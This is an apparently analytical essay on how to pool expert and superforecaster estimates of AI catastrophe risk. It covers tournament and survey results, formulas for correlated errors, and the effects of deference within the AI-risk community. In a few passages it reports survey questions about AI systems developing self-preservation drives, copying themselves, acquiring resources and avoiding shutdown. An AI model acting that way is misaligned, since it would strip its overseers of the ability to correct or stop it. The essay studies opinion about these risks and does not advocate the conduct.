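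But the expected speed of AI progress does affect the estimates. *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* takes a model of when AI will transform the economy and replaces the researcher Ajeya Cotra's figures for hardware, spending and algorithms with the superforecasters' figures. This moves the median date from 2050, Cotra's estimate in 2020, to about 2090. Someone who expects such systems only in 2090 has little reason to fear that they will cause extinction by 2100.

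A survey after the tournament asked participants for the chance of extinction by 2100 if artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as cheap AI systems that can fully substitute for human labour, arrives by 2070. With that assumption, the superforecasters' median rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' rose from 2% to 6%. (The unconditional figures are lower than those in the main table because they cover only people who answered the survey.) So if the superforecasters' only mistake was to doubt that AGI would arrive by 2070, correcting it would multiply their estimate by about four. The experts' estimate would triple, so the gap between the groups would shrink only from a factor of nine to a factor of six.

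The correction could be larger if AGI arrives long before 2070, because there would be more years for something to go wrong. When the survey extended the deadline to 2200, the superforecasters' median rose to 3%. Even so, most of the disagreement is about what happens after AGI arrives, and the institute ran a follow-up project in 2023 to find out why the two camps differ on that.

The miss could still carry over through a habit of thought. A forecaster who expects little to change will be right about most questions, as the success of the no-change rule shows, but will underestimate both rapid progress and unprecedented disasters. A group selected for its record on ordinary short-range questions may well contain many such people. The experts may have the opposite habit, since they chose to work on these risks. Both effects are plausible, but neither has been measured.

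The next set of tournament questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%. If he has, that will be strong evidence that both groups, especially the superforecasters, were wrong about timing, and the forecasts to use will then be the ones they made conditional on AGI.

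## Surveys of AI researchers and the two schools of opinion on AI risk

The follow-up to the tournament ran for eight weeks in April and May 2023. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, describe it as an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree try to state each other's case fairly and to agree on what evidence would change their minds. Eleven sceptics and eleven people worried about AI took part, and both groups estimated the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100. An existential catastrophe meant extinction, or a collapse that keeps the population below 1 million or world output below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12% over the project, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%.

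### Eight weeks of argument

The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts from the tournament, all of whom had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1%. For the concerned group, staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, suggested people, and the researchers then looked more widely for AI safety researchers and for generalists who knew the subject. In its summary, the Forecasting Research Institute says that the referrals came from Open Philanthropy staff and the wider EA community. Any mistake common in that community could therefore affect most of the concerned group's eleven estimates.

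The sceptics put in a median of 80 hours and the concerned participants 31, partly because the sceptics had more to read. They were assigned *Most Important Century*, a series of essays by Holden Karnofsky on why advanced AI could make this century decisive, and other texts that Open Philanthropy staff recommended. Most of them also attended three question sessions with specialists in AI risk. Every two weeks each participant had a call with someone from the other side, and each had to summarise the other's view. By the end, both groups could list the other side's best arguments in much the same terms as that side used.

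The sceptics had read the arguments, understood them and kept their estimates. The odds implied by the two groups' medians differed by a factor of 333 at the start and about 208 at the end, so the odds from at least one median are off by a factor of 14 or more. If reading the same texts were enough to make people agree, the gap should have closed much further. The members of each group must share something other than the texts they read, and Rosenberg and colleagues suggest that it is a starting point. The sceptics tended to assume that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted arguments with many steps. The concerned participants started from the many species that died out after a more intelligent one arrived, as large mammals did on most continents after humans came, and they gave theoretical arguments more weight. An error in either starting point would affect a whole group,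 and averaging the group's estimates would not remove it.

The concerned participants' first estimates were also much closer together. They ran from 4% to 65%, a factor of 45 in the odds, while the sceptics' ran from 0.0000001% to 3%, a factor of about 31 million. The concerned participants also agreed more than the sceptics about what would change their minds. For seven of the proposed short-range questions, all eleven would worry less if the answer was yes, and for two they would all worry more. They may have agreed because they had a better worked-out picture of the problem or because they had learned the same picture from one another, and their agreement would look the same in either case.

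The few changes of mind during the project were not independent either. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised theirs. Three of the six gave the same reason, that governments and the public had started to take AI risk seriously after OpenAI released GPT-4 that spring. Three revisions prompted by the same news are weaker evidence than three prompted by separate findings.

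### Waiting for one's peers to change their minds

Participants also looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would shift their estimates of catastrophe. Rosenberg and colleagues scored each question by how much a person could expect to learn from its answer, as a percentage of what they would learn from knowing whether the catastrophe will happen. A question scores well if its answer is hard to predict and would change the estimate a lot.

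Among the questions that resolve by 2030, each group's best one was about whether people like themselves would change their minds. The sceptics' best question was whether the tournament's median superforecaster would put the chance of extinction from AI at 5% or more in 2030. The concerned group's was whether at least three of five named researchers in AI alignment (how to make AI systems pursue what people want) would say by 2030 that their own estimate of the chance of catastrophe had halved. The table gives medians.

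| Question and group | Chance of yes | Estimate of catastrophe if yes | Estimate if no | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters reach 5%: sceptics | 5% | 1% | 0.02% | 1.15% |
| Superforecasters reach 5%: concerned | 30% | 28% | 17% | 0.43% |
| Alignment researchers halve: sceptics | 3% | 0.10% | 0.10% | 0% |
| Alignment researchers halve: concerned | 20% | 6% | 32% | 2.43% |

The median sceptic would not change their estimate if the alignment researchers changed their minds, but would raise it from 0.1% to 1% if the superforecasters did. The median concerned participant would lower theirs from 25% to 6% if the alignment researchers halved their estimates, a proportionally larger cut than the halving itself.

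This could be conformity, but Rosenberg and colleagues think it more likely that participants expect their peers to change their minds only if important new information turns up. Following them would then be sensible, but it would still make the group's opinions move together. Suppose that in 2030 three alignment researchers halve their estimates because of one encouraging result, and thousands of people who trust them follow. A survey would find a large shift in opinion that rested entirely on one result and three people's judgment.

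No question on the list would do much to bring the groups' views together. The best question was whether METR, or a similar group, would find by 2030 that AI systems can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. Participants' forecasts imply that learning the answer would narrow the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. The question about alignment researchers would widen the gap, because only one side would change its view in response to the answer.

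The two sides agreed on some matters, and would share any error there. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI will outperform humans in more than 95% of economically important fields by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. They were also fairly close on the chance that AI does severe harm at some point in the next thousand years, at 30% for the sceptics and 40% for the concerned participants.

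### Most AI researchers do not know the arguments

Rosenberg and colleagues picked people for their opposed views, so their project does not show how common either view is. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a survey of a broader group. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe.) Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and 111 (about 10%) replied. Two-thirds of the respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% in AI safety.

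Respondents rated nine statements on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Those who thought people overstate catastrophic risks also tended to think that future AIs will be tools without goals of their own and that we can always switch them off. Field calls this cluster of beliefs "AI as controllable tool". The opposite cluster, "AI as uncontrollable agent", combines the belief that advanced AIs will develop drives for self-preservation and control with the belief that researchers should be concerned about catastrophe. The table gives average ratings for four of the statements.

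| Statement | AI safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn AIs off if they behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Existing methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |

The safety researchers' views differed from those of the other respondents, but there were only about ten of them, and most came from a single fellowship programme in Cambridge that also funded the survey. As in the adversarial collaboration, the people most worried about AI came largely through one network.

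These are clusters of beliefs, and they do not imply that people divide into two camps. Ratings of the claim that the risks are overstated had a standard deviation of 1.2. It would have been 2 if half the respondents had strongly agreed and half had strongly disagreed, and 1.4 if they had spread evenly over the five answers. This suggests that many people chose something in the middle. The two schools are probably better described as the ends of a range, with most researchers between them.

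Field also asked respondents how well they knew certain ideas. One was instrumental convergence, the claim that most goals would lead a capable AI to seek power and protect itself, because both are useful for almost any purpose. This claim is central to the case for worrying about AI, but 63% of respondents had never heard of it or had heard only the name, and 21% knew it well or fairly well. The alignment problem was better known. 47% knew it at least fairly well, and 33% had never heard of it or had heard only the name.

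A common reason for discounting expert opinion on AI risk is that the experts have all read the same few arguments. That may well be true of the concerned cluster, whose members know these arguments best, but it can't be true of AI researchers in general if most of them barely know one of the central arguments.

But researchers who have not read the same arguments can still make the same mistake. Only 27% of Field's respondents agreed that existing methods can produce AGI, which the survey defined as AI that is better at science and engineering research than the best human scientists. In the same survey, 42% agreed that AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about. Researchers can pick up such views from the same university courses and from years of working with systems that kept breaking, without reading anything about AI risk. If existing methods lead to AGI, most of the respondents will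 have been wrong for the same reason.

Respondents can also know an argument without knowing its name. Of those surveyed, 51% agreed that self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs, though far fewer knew the term for the theory that predicts this. Some may have worked the idea out for themselves, and others may have picked it up from films or the news.

Field suggests that scepticism about AI risk may come more from unfamiliarity with the literature than from disagreement with it. The evidence for this is fairly weak. Familiarity with instrumental convergence correlated at −0.23 with the view that the risks are overstated, so it accounts for about 5% of the variation in that view. The causation could also run the other way, because people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it.

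An experiment within the survey tested the suggestion more directly. Each respondent read one of four short texts, chosen at random. Three were warnings, by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, the engineer Bill Joy and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, and the fourth was a magazine article about AI that did not mention existential risk. Respondents became slightly more concerned on average, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance. Only 87 people reached this part of the survey, about 22 for each text, and they read for under five minutes, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect.

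The adversarial collaboration was much more intensive, with participants spending a median of 80 hours on it, but it moved the median sceptic's estimate by 0.02 percentage points. Those sceptics were harder to persuade than most, since they had kept their low estimates through the tournament's debates. Even so, I would not expect the two schools to merge if more researchers read the arguments.

### The effective number of two schools

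Clemen and Winkler's formula uses one correlation for every pair of experts, but it extends easily to groups. Suppose there are K groups of m equally accurate people. The errors of two people in the same group have correlation w, and the errors of two people in different groups have correlation b. Each person then has m − 1 colleagues inside the group and (K − 1)m people outside it, so adding up the variances and covariances as before gives

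n_eff = Km / [1 + (m − 1)w + (K − 1)mb]

If experts fall into two equal groups, with a correlation of 0.6 between judgments within each group and none between groups, the 22 people in the adversarial collaboration count as 22/7, or 3.1, independent experts. Two thousand people would count as 2,000/600.4, or 3.3. As the groups grow, the effective number approaches K/[w + (K − 1)b], where K is the number of groups, w is the correlation within groups and b is the correlation between them. Here that limit is 2/0.6, or 3.3.

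These correlations are illustrative because nobody has measured them for AI catastrophe. The table shows the ceiling for two groups of equal size under other assumptions.

| Correlation within groups (w) | b = 0 | b = 0.1 | b = 0.2 | b = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 6.7 | 5.0 | 4.0 | 3.3 |
| 0.4 | 5.0 | 4.0 | 3.3 | 2.9 |
| 0.6 | 3.3 | 2.9 | 2.5 | 2.2 |
| 0.8 | 2.5 | 2.2 | 2.0 | 1.8 |

Some evidence suggests that b is above zero. Both sides of the collaboration expected powerful AI by 2100, and both groups in the 2022 tournament underestimated how fast AI would improve. But b could also be below zero if the schools tend to err in opposite directions. With w at 0.6 and b at −0.3, the ceiling would be 6.7. In all of these cases, two schools of any size are worth fewer than seven independent experts.

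The gaps between groups provide a rough check on the numbers. Suppose again that one person's odds are typically off by a factor of ten. With w at 0.6 and b at 0, the averages of two large schools would typically differ by a factor of about 12. The tournament's experts and superforecasters differed by a factor of 8 on extinction from AI, which is consistent with w at 0.6 but also with many other values. The factor of 208 in the adversarial collaboration is much larger than expected under these assumptions, which is unsurprising because the organisers recruited people from the two extremes.

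Adding one person whose errors are unrelated to those of either school would raise the effective number of experts from 3.3 to 4.3, the same gain as in a single panel. Doubling the two schools from 2,000 to 4,000 people would raise it by about 0.001.

The formula assumes groups of equal size, which a survey will rarely produce. With a nine-to-one split, w at 0.6 and b at 0, a plain average is equivalent to only 2.0 independent experts. The pooled estimate also depends on the mix. Averaging the log-odds of the collaboration's final medians, 0.12% for the sceptics and 20% for the concerned, gives 1.7% if both schools get equal weight. With nine sceptics for every concerned person it gives 0.2%, and with the proportions reversed it gives 13%. The choice of whom to invite can therefore change the estimate by a factor of more than sixty, even if every expert's view stays the same.

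### What 2,778 AI authors can establish

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), by Katja Grace and colleagues, reports the best-known survey of AI researchers. The 2023 survey covered 2,778 people who had published in leading AI conferences and journals. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), 1,321 of them estimated the probability that AI causes human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", with a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%.

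These figures show what researchers thought three years ago. Collectively, the respondents gave at least even odds that by 2028 AI would be able to build a payment website from scratch or fine-tune a language model without help, and AI agents now do work of this kind. Results from a newer wave have been slow to appear. When AlexChalk (2025), in *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*, asked for more recent surveys, Grace replied in July 2025 that the 2024 results should be out soon. AI Impacts, the group that runs the survey, had posted no results from it on its blog by the end of October 2025. Todd cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 researchers, which may be the same wave.

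Suppose we use the 2023 median to estimate the risk itself. If the 1,321 answers were independent and each was typically off by a factor of ten in the odds, the median would typically be off by only about 8%, for a range of 4.6% to 5.4%. If the respondents formed two equal schools, with a correlation of 0.6 within each school and 0 between them, the range would be 1.5% to 16%. With a nine-to-one split, it would be 1% to 21%. The last two ranges would have been nearly the same with only 100 respondents.

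Different groups can give very different answers to nearly the same question. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that the audience at a Harvard event on the subject gave a mean estimate of 50.5% before the discussion began. The paper attributes the difference from the 2023 survey partly to self-selection in the audience, and also to changes in the question and two years of AI progress. The audience's mean is not a reliable measurement of the risk. The AI authors in the 2023 survey are a less obviously selected group, but their average also depends on who goes into AI research and what they learn there.

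The survey is far better at showing how opinion is distributed. A mistake that all AI researchers share causes no error here, because the aim is to estimate what they think. Each respondent is a separate draw from the population of researchers, so the effective number is the full 1,321. If 40% of them give a certain answer, the share in the whole population should be within about 3 percentage points of that, ignoring any bias from people who did not reply.

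Half the respondents gave 5% or less, so the other half must have averaged at least 27% for the mean to reach 16.2%. Opinion therefore varied widely, and a large minority saw a serious risk. According to the summary in *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025), between 37.8% and 51.4% of respondents, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. These results are good evidence against both the claim that only a fringe of AI researchers takes the danger seriously and the claim that the field agrees the risk is high.

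A large survey can help with the risk estimate indirectly, by showing which opinions go together. If the answers fall into schools, as Field found on a small scale, researchers can average each school separately and choose how much weight to give it, instead of letting the weights depend on who happened to be recruited.

### Panels that answer more than once

Repeated questioning changes the effective number of independent experts. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Noetel 2026) reports a Delphi study in which 272 AI experts rated 24 risks over three rounds in late 2025. Participants in a Delphi study usually see a summary of the group's answers after each round and can then revise their own, so the answers tend to converge.

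Suppose each expert's error has a variance of 1, of which 0.4 is shared, and after seeing the results everyone moves halfway to the group's average. The private part of the variance falls from 0.6 to 0.15, because halving a deviation divides its variance by four, while the shared part stays at 0.4. The error correlation therefore rises from 0.4 to 0.73, and the ceiling on the effective number of experts falls from 2.5 to 1.4. The group's average is unchanged, so it is as accurate as before. The effective number fell because each expert's estimate became more accurate by borrowing from the others. The narrower spread after the last round is no reason to trust the average more than after the first, unless people also exchanged reasons that corrected a shared mistake.

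The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP, asks the same people new questions every month. It has more than 300 experts, including computer scientists, economists, people in the AI industry and policy researchers, as well as 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. Its ninth wave ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026 and asked about a catastrophe caused by AI, which, as in the tournament, meant the death of over a tenth of humanity within five years. Experts answered for two scenarios. Under slow progress, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant to human workers. Under rapid progress, it can match or surpass the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives these medians for the experts:

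| AI catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

With two equal schools and the same illustrative correlations, the estimate for 2100 would range from 0.6% to 6.7% under slow progress and from 3% to 28% under rapid progress. The ratio between the scenarios is more reliable than either estimate because the same experts answered for both. If they all overstate the danger of AI by some factor, that factor raises both estimates and largely cancels in the ratio. Any mistake they share about how much speed matters would still affect it. In their written reasons, both optimists and pessimists said that fast progress leaves less time for policy and society to adapt.

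Splitting the forecast by scenario also removes one error that the experts share, their misjudgment of how quickly AI will improve. In a survey wave that closed in December 2025, the median expert predicted that the best AI system would score 14% on a set of hard programming problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. The test had only 15 problems at the time, so luck may have played a part. But the forecast was too low, as such forecasts usually are, and by spring 2026 both experts and superforecasters had raised their expectations of AI's impact, according to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). A reader who thinks that progress is now closer to the rapid scenario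 can use the 10% without relying on the panel's view of how fast AI will improve.

Recruiting experts from several professions does not seem to have given the panel separate schools of opinion. In the first three waves, the institute made 408 comparisons between the forecasts of computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists. Only 32 showed a statistically significant difference, not many more than the 20 or so expected by chance. Individual experts disagreed widely, but not along professional lines. Forecasts from an economist and a computer scientist are therefore probably no more independent than forecasts from two computer scientists.

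The size of that individual disagreement does not determine how correlated the errors are. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the project's white paper, divides the variation in the forecasts into two roughly equal parts, the uncertainty each expert expresses and the disagreement between experts. If each part is D and the experts judge their own uncertainty correctly, a typical expert's squared error is also D. The disagreement accounts for all of that error, so the experts' errors are independent and averaging removes nearly all of them. If instead the experts are overconfident, and the expected squared error of the panel's average is the combined spread of 2D, a typical expert's squared error is 2D plus the disagreement, or 3D. The effective number of experts is then 3D/2D, or 1.5, for a panel of more than 300.

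## Deference among people who work on AI risk

Experts' errors also become correlated when experts adopt one another's conclusions. In October 2022, Sam Clarke asked readers of the discussion sites EA Forum and LessWrong whom they deferred to most, second-most and third-most on AI timelines, meaning forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive. Ninety-one people answered (Clarke 2023, *Deference on AI timelines*). They most often named themselves and Ajeya Cotra, who built the 2020 model of when AI will transform the economy, each at least twice as often as any other answer.

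Next came Daniel Kokotajlo, Holden Karnofsky, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the organisation that became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Clarke thinks some of these people's views depend on similar assumptions, and groups Cotra, her model, Karnofsky and Christiano into one cluster around Open Philanthropy, and Yudkowsky and MIRI into another. A respondent who consulted Cotra, Karnofsky and Christiano may therefore have had something closer to one independent source than three.

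The respondents were volunteers, and they answered before the release of ChatGPT, so a survey today might produce other names. Clarke also suspects that some of the people named less often defer to those named more often. Respondents may have overstated how much they relied on their own judgment, because people in these circles admire independent thinking. The survey did not ask how much weight respondents gave to other people's views, although that weight matters a great deal.

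### Good for each person, bad for the group

Suppose 100 people and a leader each estimate the log-odds of a catastrophe, with independent errors of variance 1. Each of the 100 then reports the midpoint between their own estimate and the leader's. Each report has an error variance of 1/4 + 1/4 = 0.5, so it is more accurate on average than the follower's own estimate.

The average of the 100 reports is half the average of their own estimates plus half the leader's estimate. Its error variance is 0.01/4 + 1/4 = 0.2525, compared with 0.01 if nobody had deferred. The crowd is now worth about four people who think for themselves. (Clemen and Winkler's formula gives two, because it counts experts as accurate as the panel's members, and deference has made the members twice as accurate.)

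A more accurate leader does less damage if followers still give the leader half the weight. If the leader's error variance is 0.25, the average of the reports has a variance of 0.065, and the crowd is equivalent to about fifteen independent people. But a sensible follower would give such a leader more weight, because the weight that minimises a follower's own error is 1/(1 + v), where v is the leader's error variance. That weight rises from 50% when v is 1 to 80% when v is 0.25. At 80%, each follower's report is more accurate than at 50%, but the crowd is equivalent to only six independent people.

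| Weight on the leader | Follower's error variance, v = 1 | Crowd is worth, v = 1 | Follower's error variance, v = 0.25 | Crowd is worth, v = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 100 | 1.00 | 100 |
| 10% | 0.82 | 55 | 0.81 | 94 |
| 25% | 0.63 | 15 | 0.58 | 47 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 4.0 | 0.31 | 15 |
| 80% | 0.68 | 1.6 | 0.20 | 6.2 |

The group's average is most accurate when each person gives the leader about 1% of the weight if v is 1, or about 4% if v is 0.25. The weight that is best for a follower is therefore far from the weight that is best for someone who wants to learn from the followers' average.

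Deference reduces the crowd's worth in this model by concentrating weight on a few estimates. Under any pattern of deference, the crowd's average is a weighted average of the 101 original estimates. If those estimates are equally accurate, the crowd is worth 1 divided by the sum of the squared weights, measured in independent experts. When everyone moves halfway toward a single leader, the leader's estimate gets about half the total weight, far more than any other estimate gets. If the 100 people instead reported in sequence, each averaging their own estimate with the previous person's report, no estimate would get more than about 2% of the total weight. The crowd would still be worth about 100 independent experts, and most members' error variance would fall to about a third.

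Real deference lies between everyone following a single leader and people in a line following one another. If each person defers halfway to one of five equally popular and independent leaders, the crowd is worth about 19 independent experts. If three of the five leaders hold the same view because they share assumptions, it is worth about nine.

In the model, influence runs in one direction, but people who work on AI risk answer one another and change their minds together. Pilditch, Hahn and Lagnado (2025), in *The problem of dependency*, argue that the usual Bayesian tools, which handle a few sources well, cannot represent even a small social network in which the sources also talk to one another. The figures above therefore illustrate how deference loses information, but nobody can yet calculate how large that loss has been in this community.

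### Reporting one's own view

People can defer to others and still share their own views if they keep two beliefs separate. An independent impression is what a person would believe if they ignored the mere fact that others disagree. An all-things-considered belief takes that disagreement into account. Aird (2021), in *Independent impressions*, recommends that people keep track of both, say which one they are reporting, and feel free to report an independent impression that differs from what better-informed people think. Aird bases decisions on the all-things-considered belief.

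In the model, this removes the conflict. A reader who receives 101 independent impressions can average them without losing information, while each follower still acts on the more accurate blend.

Aird's main reason is to avoid information cascades. Suppose people answer a yes-or-no question one after another. Each has a private clue that is right two times in three, and hears the earlier answers but not the clues behind them. If the first two people say yes, a third whose clue points to no should still say yes, because two clues outweigh one. The same is true of everyone after that. One in five such cascades settles on the wrong answer, and even if a hundred people agree, their answers reflect only two clues. If all hundred had reported their own clues, the majority would almost never be wrong.

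Clarke (2022) argues in *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to* that most people don't have time to form their own view of AI timelines, so they should at least name the people they rely on. The same applies to the probability of catastrophe. If readers knew whom people deferred to and how much, they could work out what those people's own estimates were. For example, if a crowd's average date is 2045, and everyone gave half the weight to a leader who says 2035, then the crowd's own estimates average 2055. Without the names and the weights, a reader could mistake 2045 for the average of independent estimates.

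In the comments on *Independent impressions*, xccf objected to Aird's rule for decisions, arguing that people should also choose their careers by their independent impressions. If everyone acts on much the same all-things-considered belief, too many will prepare for the most popular scenario, whereas acting on independent impressions would spread people across several. Aird accepted part of this but replied that people differ in what they are good at. Alice may think problem X matters most but be far better suited to problem Y, which Bob, whose judgment she trusts, thinks matters most. If she ignores Bob's view, she may end up in the wrong job. Both points seem right. Spreading people across scenarios is a good idea, but it takes someone who knows how many are already working on each, and individual impressions don't contain that information.

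A more basic difficulty is that people may not know their own independent impression. One person who replied to *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to* claimed that technical reasons are nearly always "disguised testimonial evidence". For example, a listener hears that AI is some number of years away because of certain facts about computing power. They believe they have weighed the facts, but they accepted the figure because an impressive person gave it. Clarke admitted to often doing this. To the extent that it happens, people who sincerely report independent impressions can still share much of the leader's error.

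People who follow Aird's norm can also look like worse forecasters. In the first version of the model, someone who reports their own estimate has an error variance of 1, while someone who quietly blends in the leader's estimate has an error variance of 0.5. A contest would rank the second person higher, although their report adds less for a reader who already knows the leader's estimate.

### How much weight to give Yudkowsky

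In June 2022, after Yudkowsky had written that humanity was almost certain to die from misaligned AI, Ben Garfinkel argued in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* that newcomers were giving that estimate too much weight. Garfinkel took AI risk seriously and granted that Yudkowsky had probably thought about it longer than anyone, but thought Yudkowsky's estimate deserved no more weight than that of any other intelligent person who had spent a long time on the subject.

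Garfinkel's evidence was a list of Yudkowsky's old forecasts. In 1999, aged about twenty, Yudkowsky guessed that transformative nanotechnology would arrive by 2010 and expected it to destroy humanity by default. In 2001 he apparently expected his own small team to build a greater-than-human AI, probably around 2008 or 2010. In a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, he imagined a few programmers with little computing power finding the key insights, after which their AI would improve itself and transform the world within weeks or less. Hanson put more weight on computing power and data, which have since proved central to AI progress. Garfinkel himself called the examples cherry-picked and said a full survey would look better for Yudkowsky.

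In the model, deferring to an overrated leader can make followers less accurate than if they had not deferred. A follower with an error variance of 1 who thinks the leader's is 0.25 gives the leader's judgment 80% of the weight. If the leader's error variance is actually 4, the follower's rises to 2.6. A leader's record of confident mistakes is therefore relevant to deciding how much to defer.

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, agreed that many people gave Yudkowsky's views too much weight but thought Garfinkel's method was wrong. Ngo argued that people who open up a new subject make more mistakes than people who wait, so he expected them to have mixed records. He recommended correcting for Yudkowsky's overconfidence and then giving the corrected view substantial weight. He thought the ideas such a thinker gets others to take seriously mattered more than the thinker's exact probabilities.

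Rohin Shah, another researcher, replied that probabilities matter a great deal to people who have to make decisions now. For example, work to prevent pandemics that could end humanity matters in only one future in 10,000 if AI is 99.99% likely to kill everyone anyway, but in half of futures if the figure is 50%. Ngo answered that people should divide their resources among a few coherent worldviews and spend each share according to that worldview, so that no single probability determines all the spending. Shah pointed out that the shares then serve the same purpose as the probabilities. Cutting one worldview's share from 50% to 30% moves a fifth of the money.

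Garfinkel later conceded that the post had not shown how to weigh Yudkowsky's experience against his misses, and that it should have explained how the examples were chosen. He still held that many readers respond to what Yudkowsky believes as well as to his reasons, which bears on how many of their opinions are independent. His evidence was that Yudkowsky's 2022 essay declaring humanity nearly doomed caused a strong reaction even though it contained no significant new arguments.

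That observation also weakens Ngo's best evidence. Ngo argued that the EA community had moved strongly in Yudkowsky's direction over the previous decade, and that this outweighed everything on Garfinkel's list. The shift is good evidence if people examined the arguments and could have rejected them, but if they moved because they admired Yudkowsky, it only repeats his opinion. Karnofsky's change of mind is more informative than most because he had publicly dismissed the risk before taking it seriously.

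### Does a follower's agreement count?

Philosophers have worked on the same question with simpler cases. Goldman's proof in *Experts* uses likelihood ratios, which measure how much more probable a piece of evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. Suppose a leader believes claims of a certain kind 80% of the time when they are true and 20% when they are false. The leader's belief then multiplies the odds by 4. A follower's agreement multiplies them again by

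P(follower agrees, given that the leader believes the claim and it is true) / P(follower agrees, given that the leader believes the claim and it is false)

For a guru's blind follower, both probabilities are 1, which is why the agreement adds nothing.

A follower who can sometimes spot a bad argument might accept the leader's case 90% of the time when the claim is true and 45% of the time when it is false. This follower's acceptance doubles the odds that the claim is true, and the two beliefs together multiply the odds by 8. Starting from even odds, the leader's belief alone raises the probability to 80%, and the follower's raises it further to 89%.

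Jennifer Lackey argued in 2013 that philosophers don't need a principle that dependent opinions count for nothing, at least among peers, meaning people equally well placed to judge. Barnett (2019), in *Belief Dependence*, sets out her argument with a logic exam in which Chad copies Beth's answer. If Chad checks the answer, or at least checks that Beth is reliable, his agreement adds something. If he would copy any answer she gave, he is irrational and so not Beth's peer, and the principle about peers doesn't apply. On Lackey's view, the critical follower's agreement also counts, because such a person looks for reasons to disagree.

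Barnett answers that a mindless copier is as accurate as the person he copies, so if peers are people who are equally accurate, one still needs a principle to explain why the copy is worthless. Barnett also offers a case in which nobody copies anyone. Dawn judges a chicken's sex by its head movements and says it is female. Millions of other people judge by its strut and say it is male. Both methods are right 90% of the time, and nobody misapplies either. An observer should think the two answers equally likely, even though the millions may never have met, because their shared method guaranteed that they would all agree.

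Barnett therefore asks how predictable the agreement was in advance. Suppose Beth is right five times in six, and Chad copies her answers but catches half her mistakes and never spoils a correct answer. They agree on a right answer ten times in twelve and on a wrong one once in twelve, so their shared answers are right 91% of the time. Beth alone is right 83% of the time, and two independent students as accurate as Beth are right 96% of the time when they agree. If Chad checks diligently but never changes a copied answer, his agreement adds no evidence, and an observer who knows this should remain 83% confident in the answer.

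Coady defends a wider class of followers, including those who choose their leader carefully but can't judge the leader's arguments. By Barnett's test, these followers provide evidence when their copying reveals that they think the leader reliable. If Chad copies Beth, an observer has some reason to trust her more, unless the observer already knew his opinion of her. Someone who tells Clarke that they defer to Cotra has already given their assessment of Cotra, so their date for advanced AI adds information only to the extent that they also gave weight to their own view.

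In another of Barnett's cases, which matches the crowd and its leader more closely, Dawn asks three friends who work independently and adopts the majority answer. If each friend is right five times in six, Dawn is right 93% of the time, which makes her the most accurate of the four. Even so, her answer adds no information for anyone who has already heard the three friends.

Agreement between two people can also be stronger evidence than it would be if their judgments were independent. Suppose two people are each right five times in six but never make the same mistake. Whenever they agree, they must be right. Barnett thinks milder versions of this are realistic, for example when two people have complementary skills. Ngo's reply to Garfinkel mentioned Christiano's list of points on which he agreed with Yudkowsky. Christiano and Yudkowsky disagree about a lot, so those agreements are stronger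 evidence than the same list would be from someone who usually sides with Yudkowsky.

### Arguments that nobody looked for

Even critical readers who never deferred could share a large error, because they can only assess the arguments that someone has found. Sempere (2023), in *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk from artificial intelligence*, writes that a small and intelligent community has spent years producing arguments that AI is dangerous, while no community has spent as much effort looking for counterarguments. Sempere quotes a fellow member of the forecasting group Samotsvety, who compares this to Christian apologetics. Full-time defenders of the faith outnumber full-time critics, so a fair-minded newcomer finds an answer to every common objection and concludes that the defenders have the better case.

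According to the quoted discussion, such an imbalance doesn't make a view false. Defenders of evolution also built up large collections of replies to creationists, and they were right. But people would feel they had won the argument whether or not their view was true.

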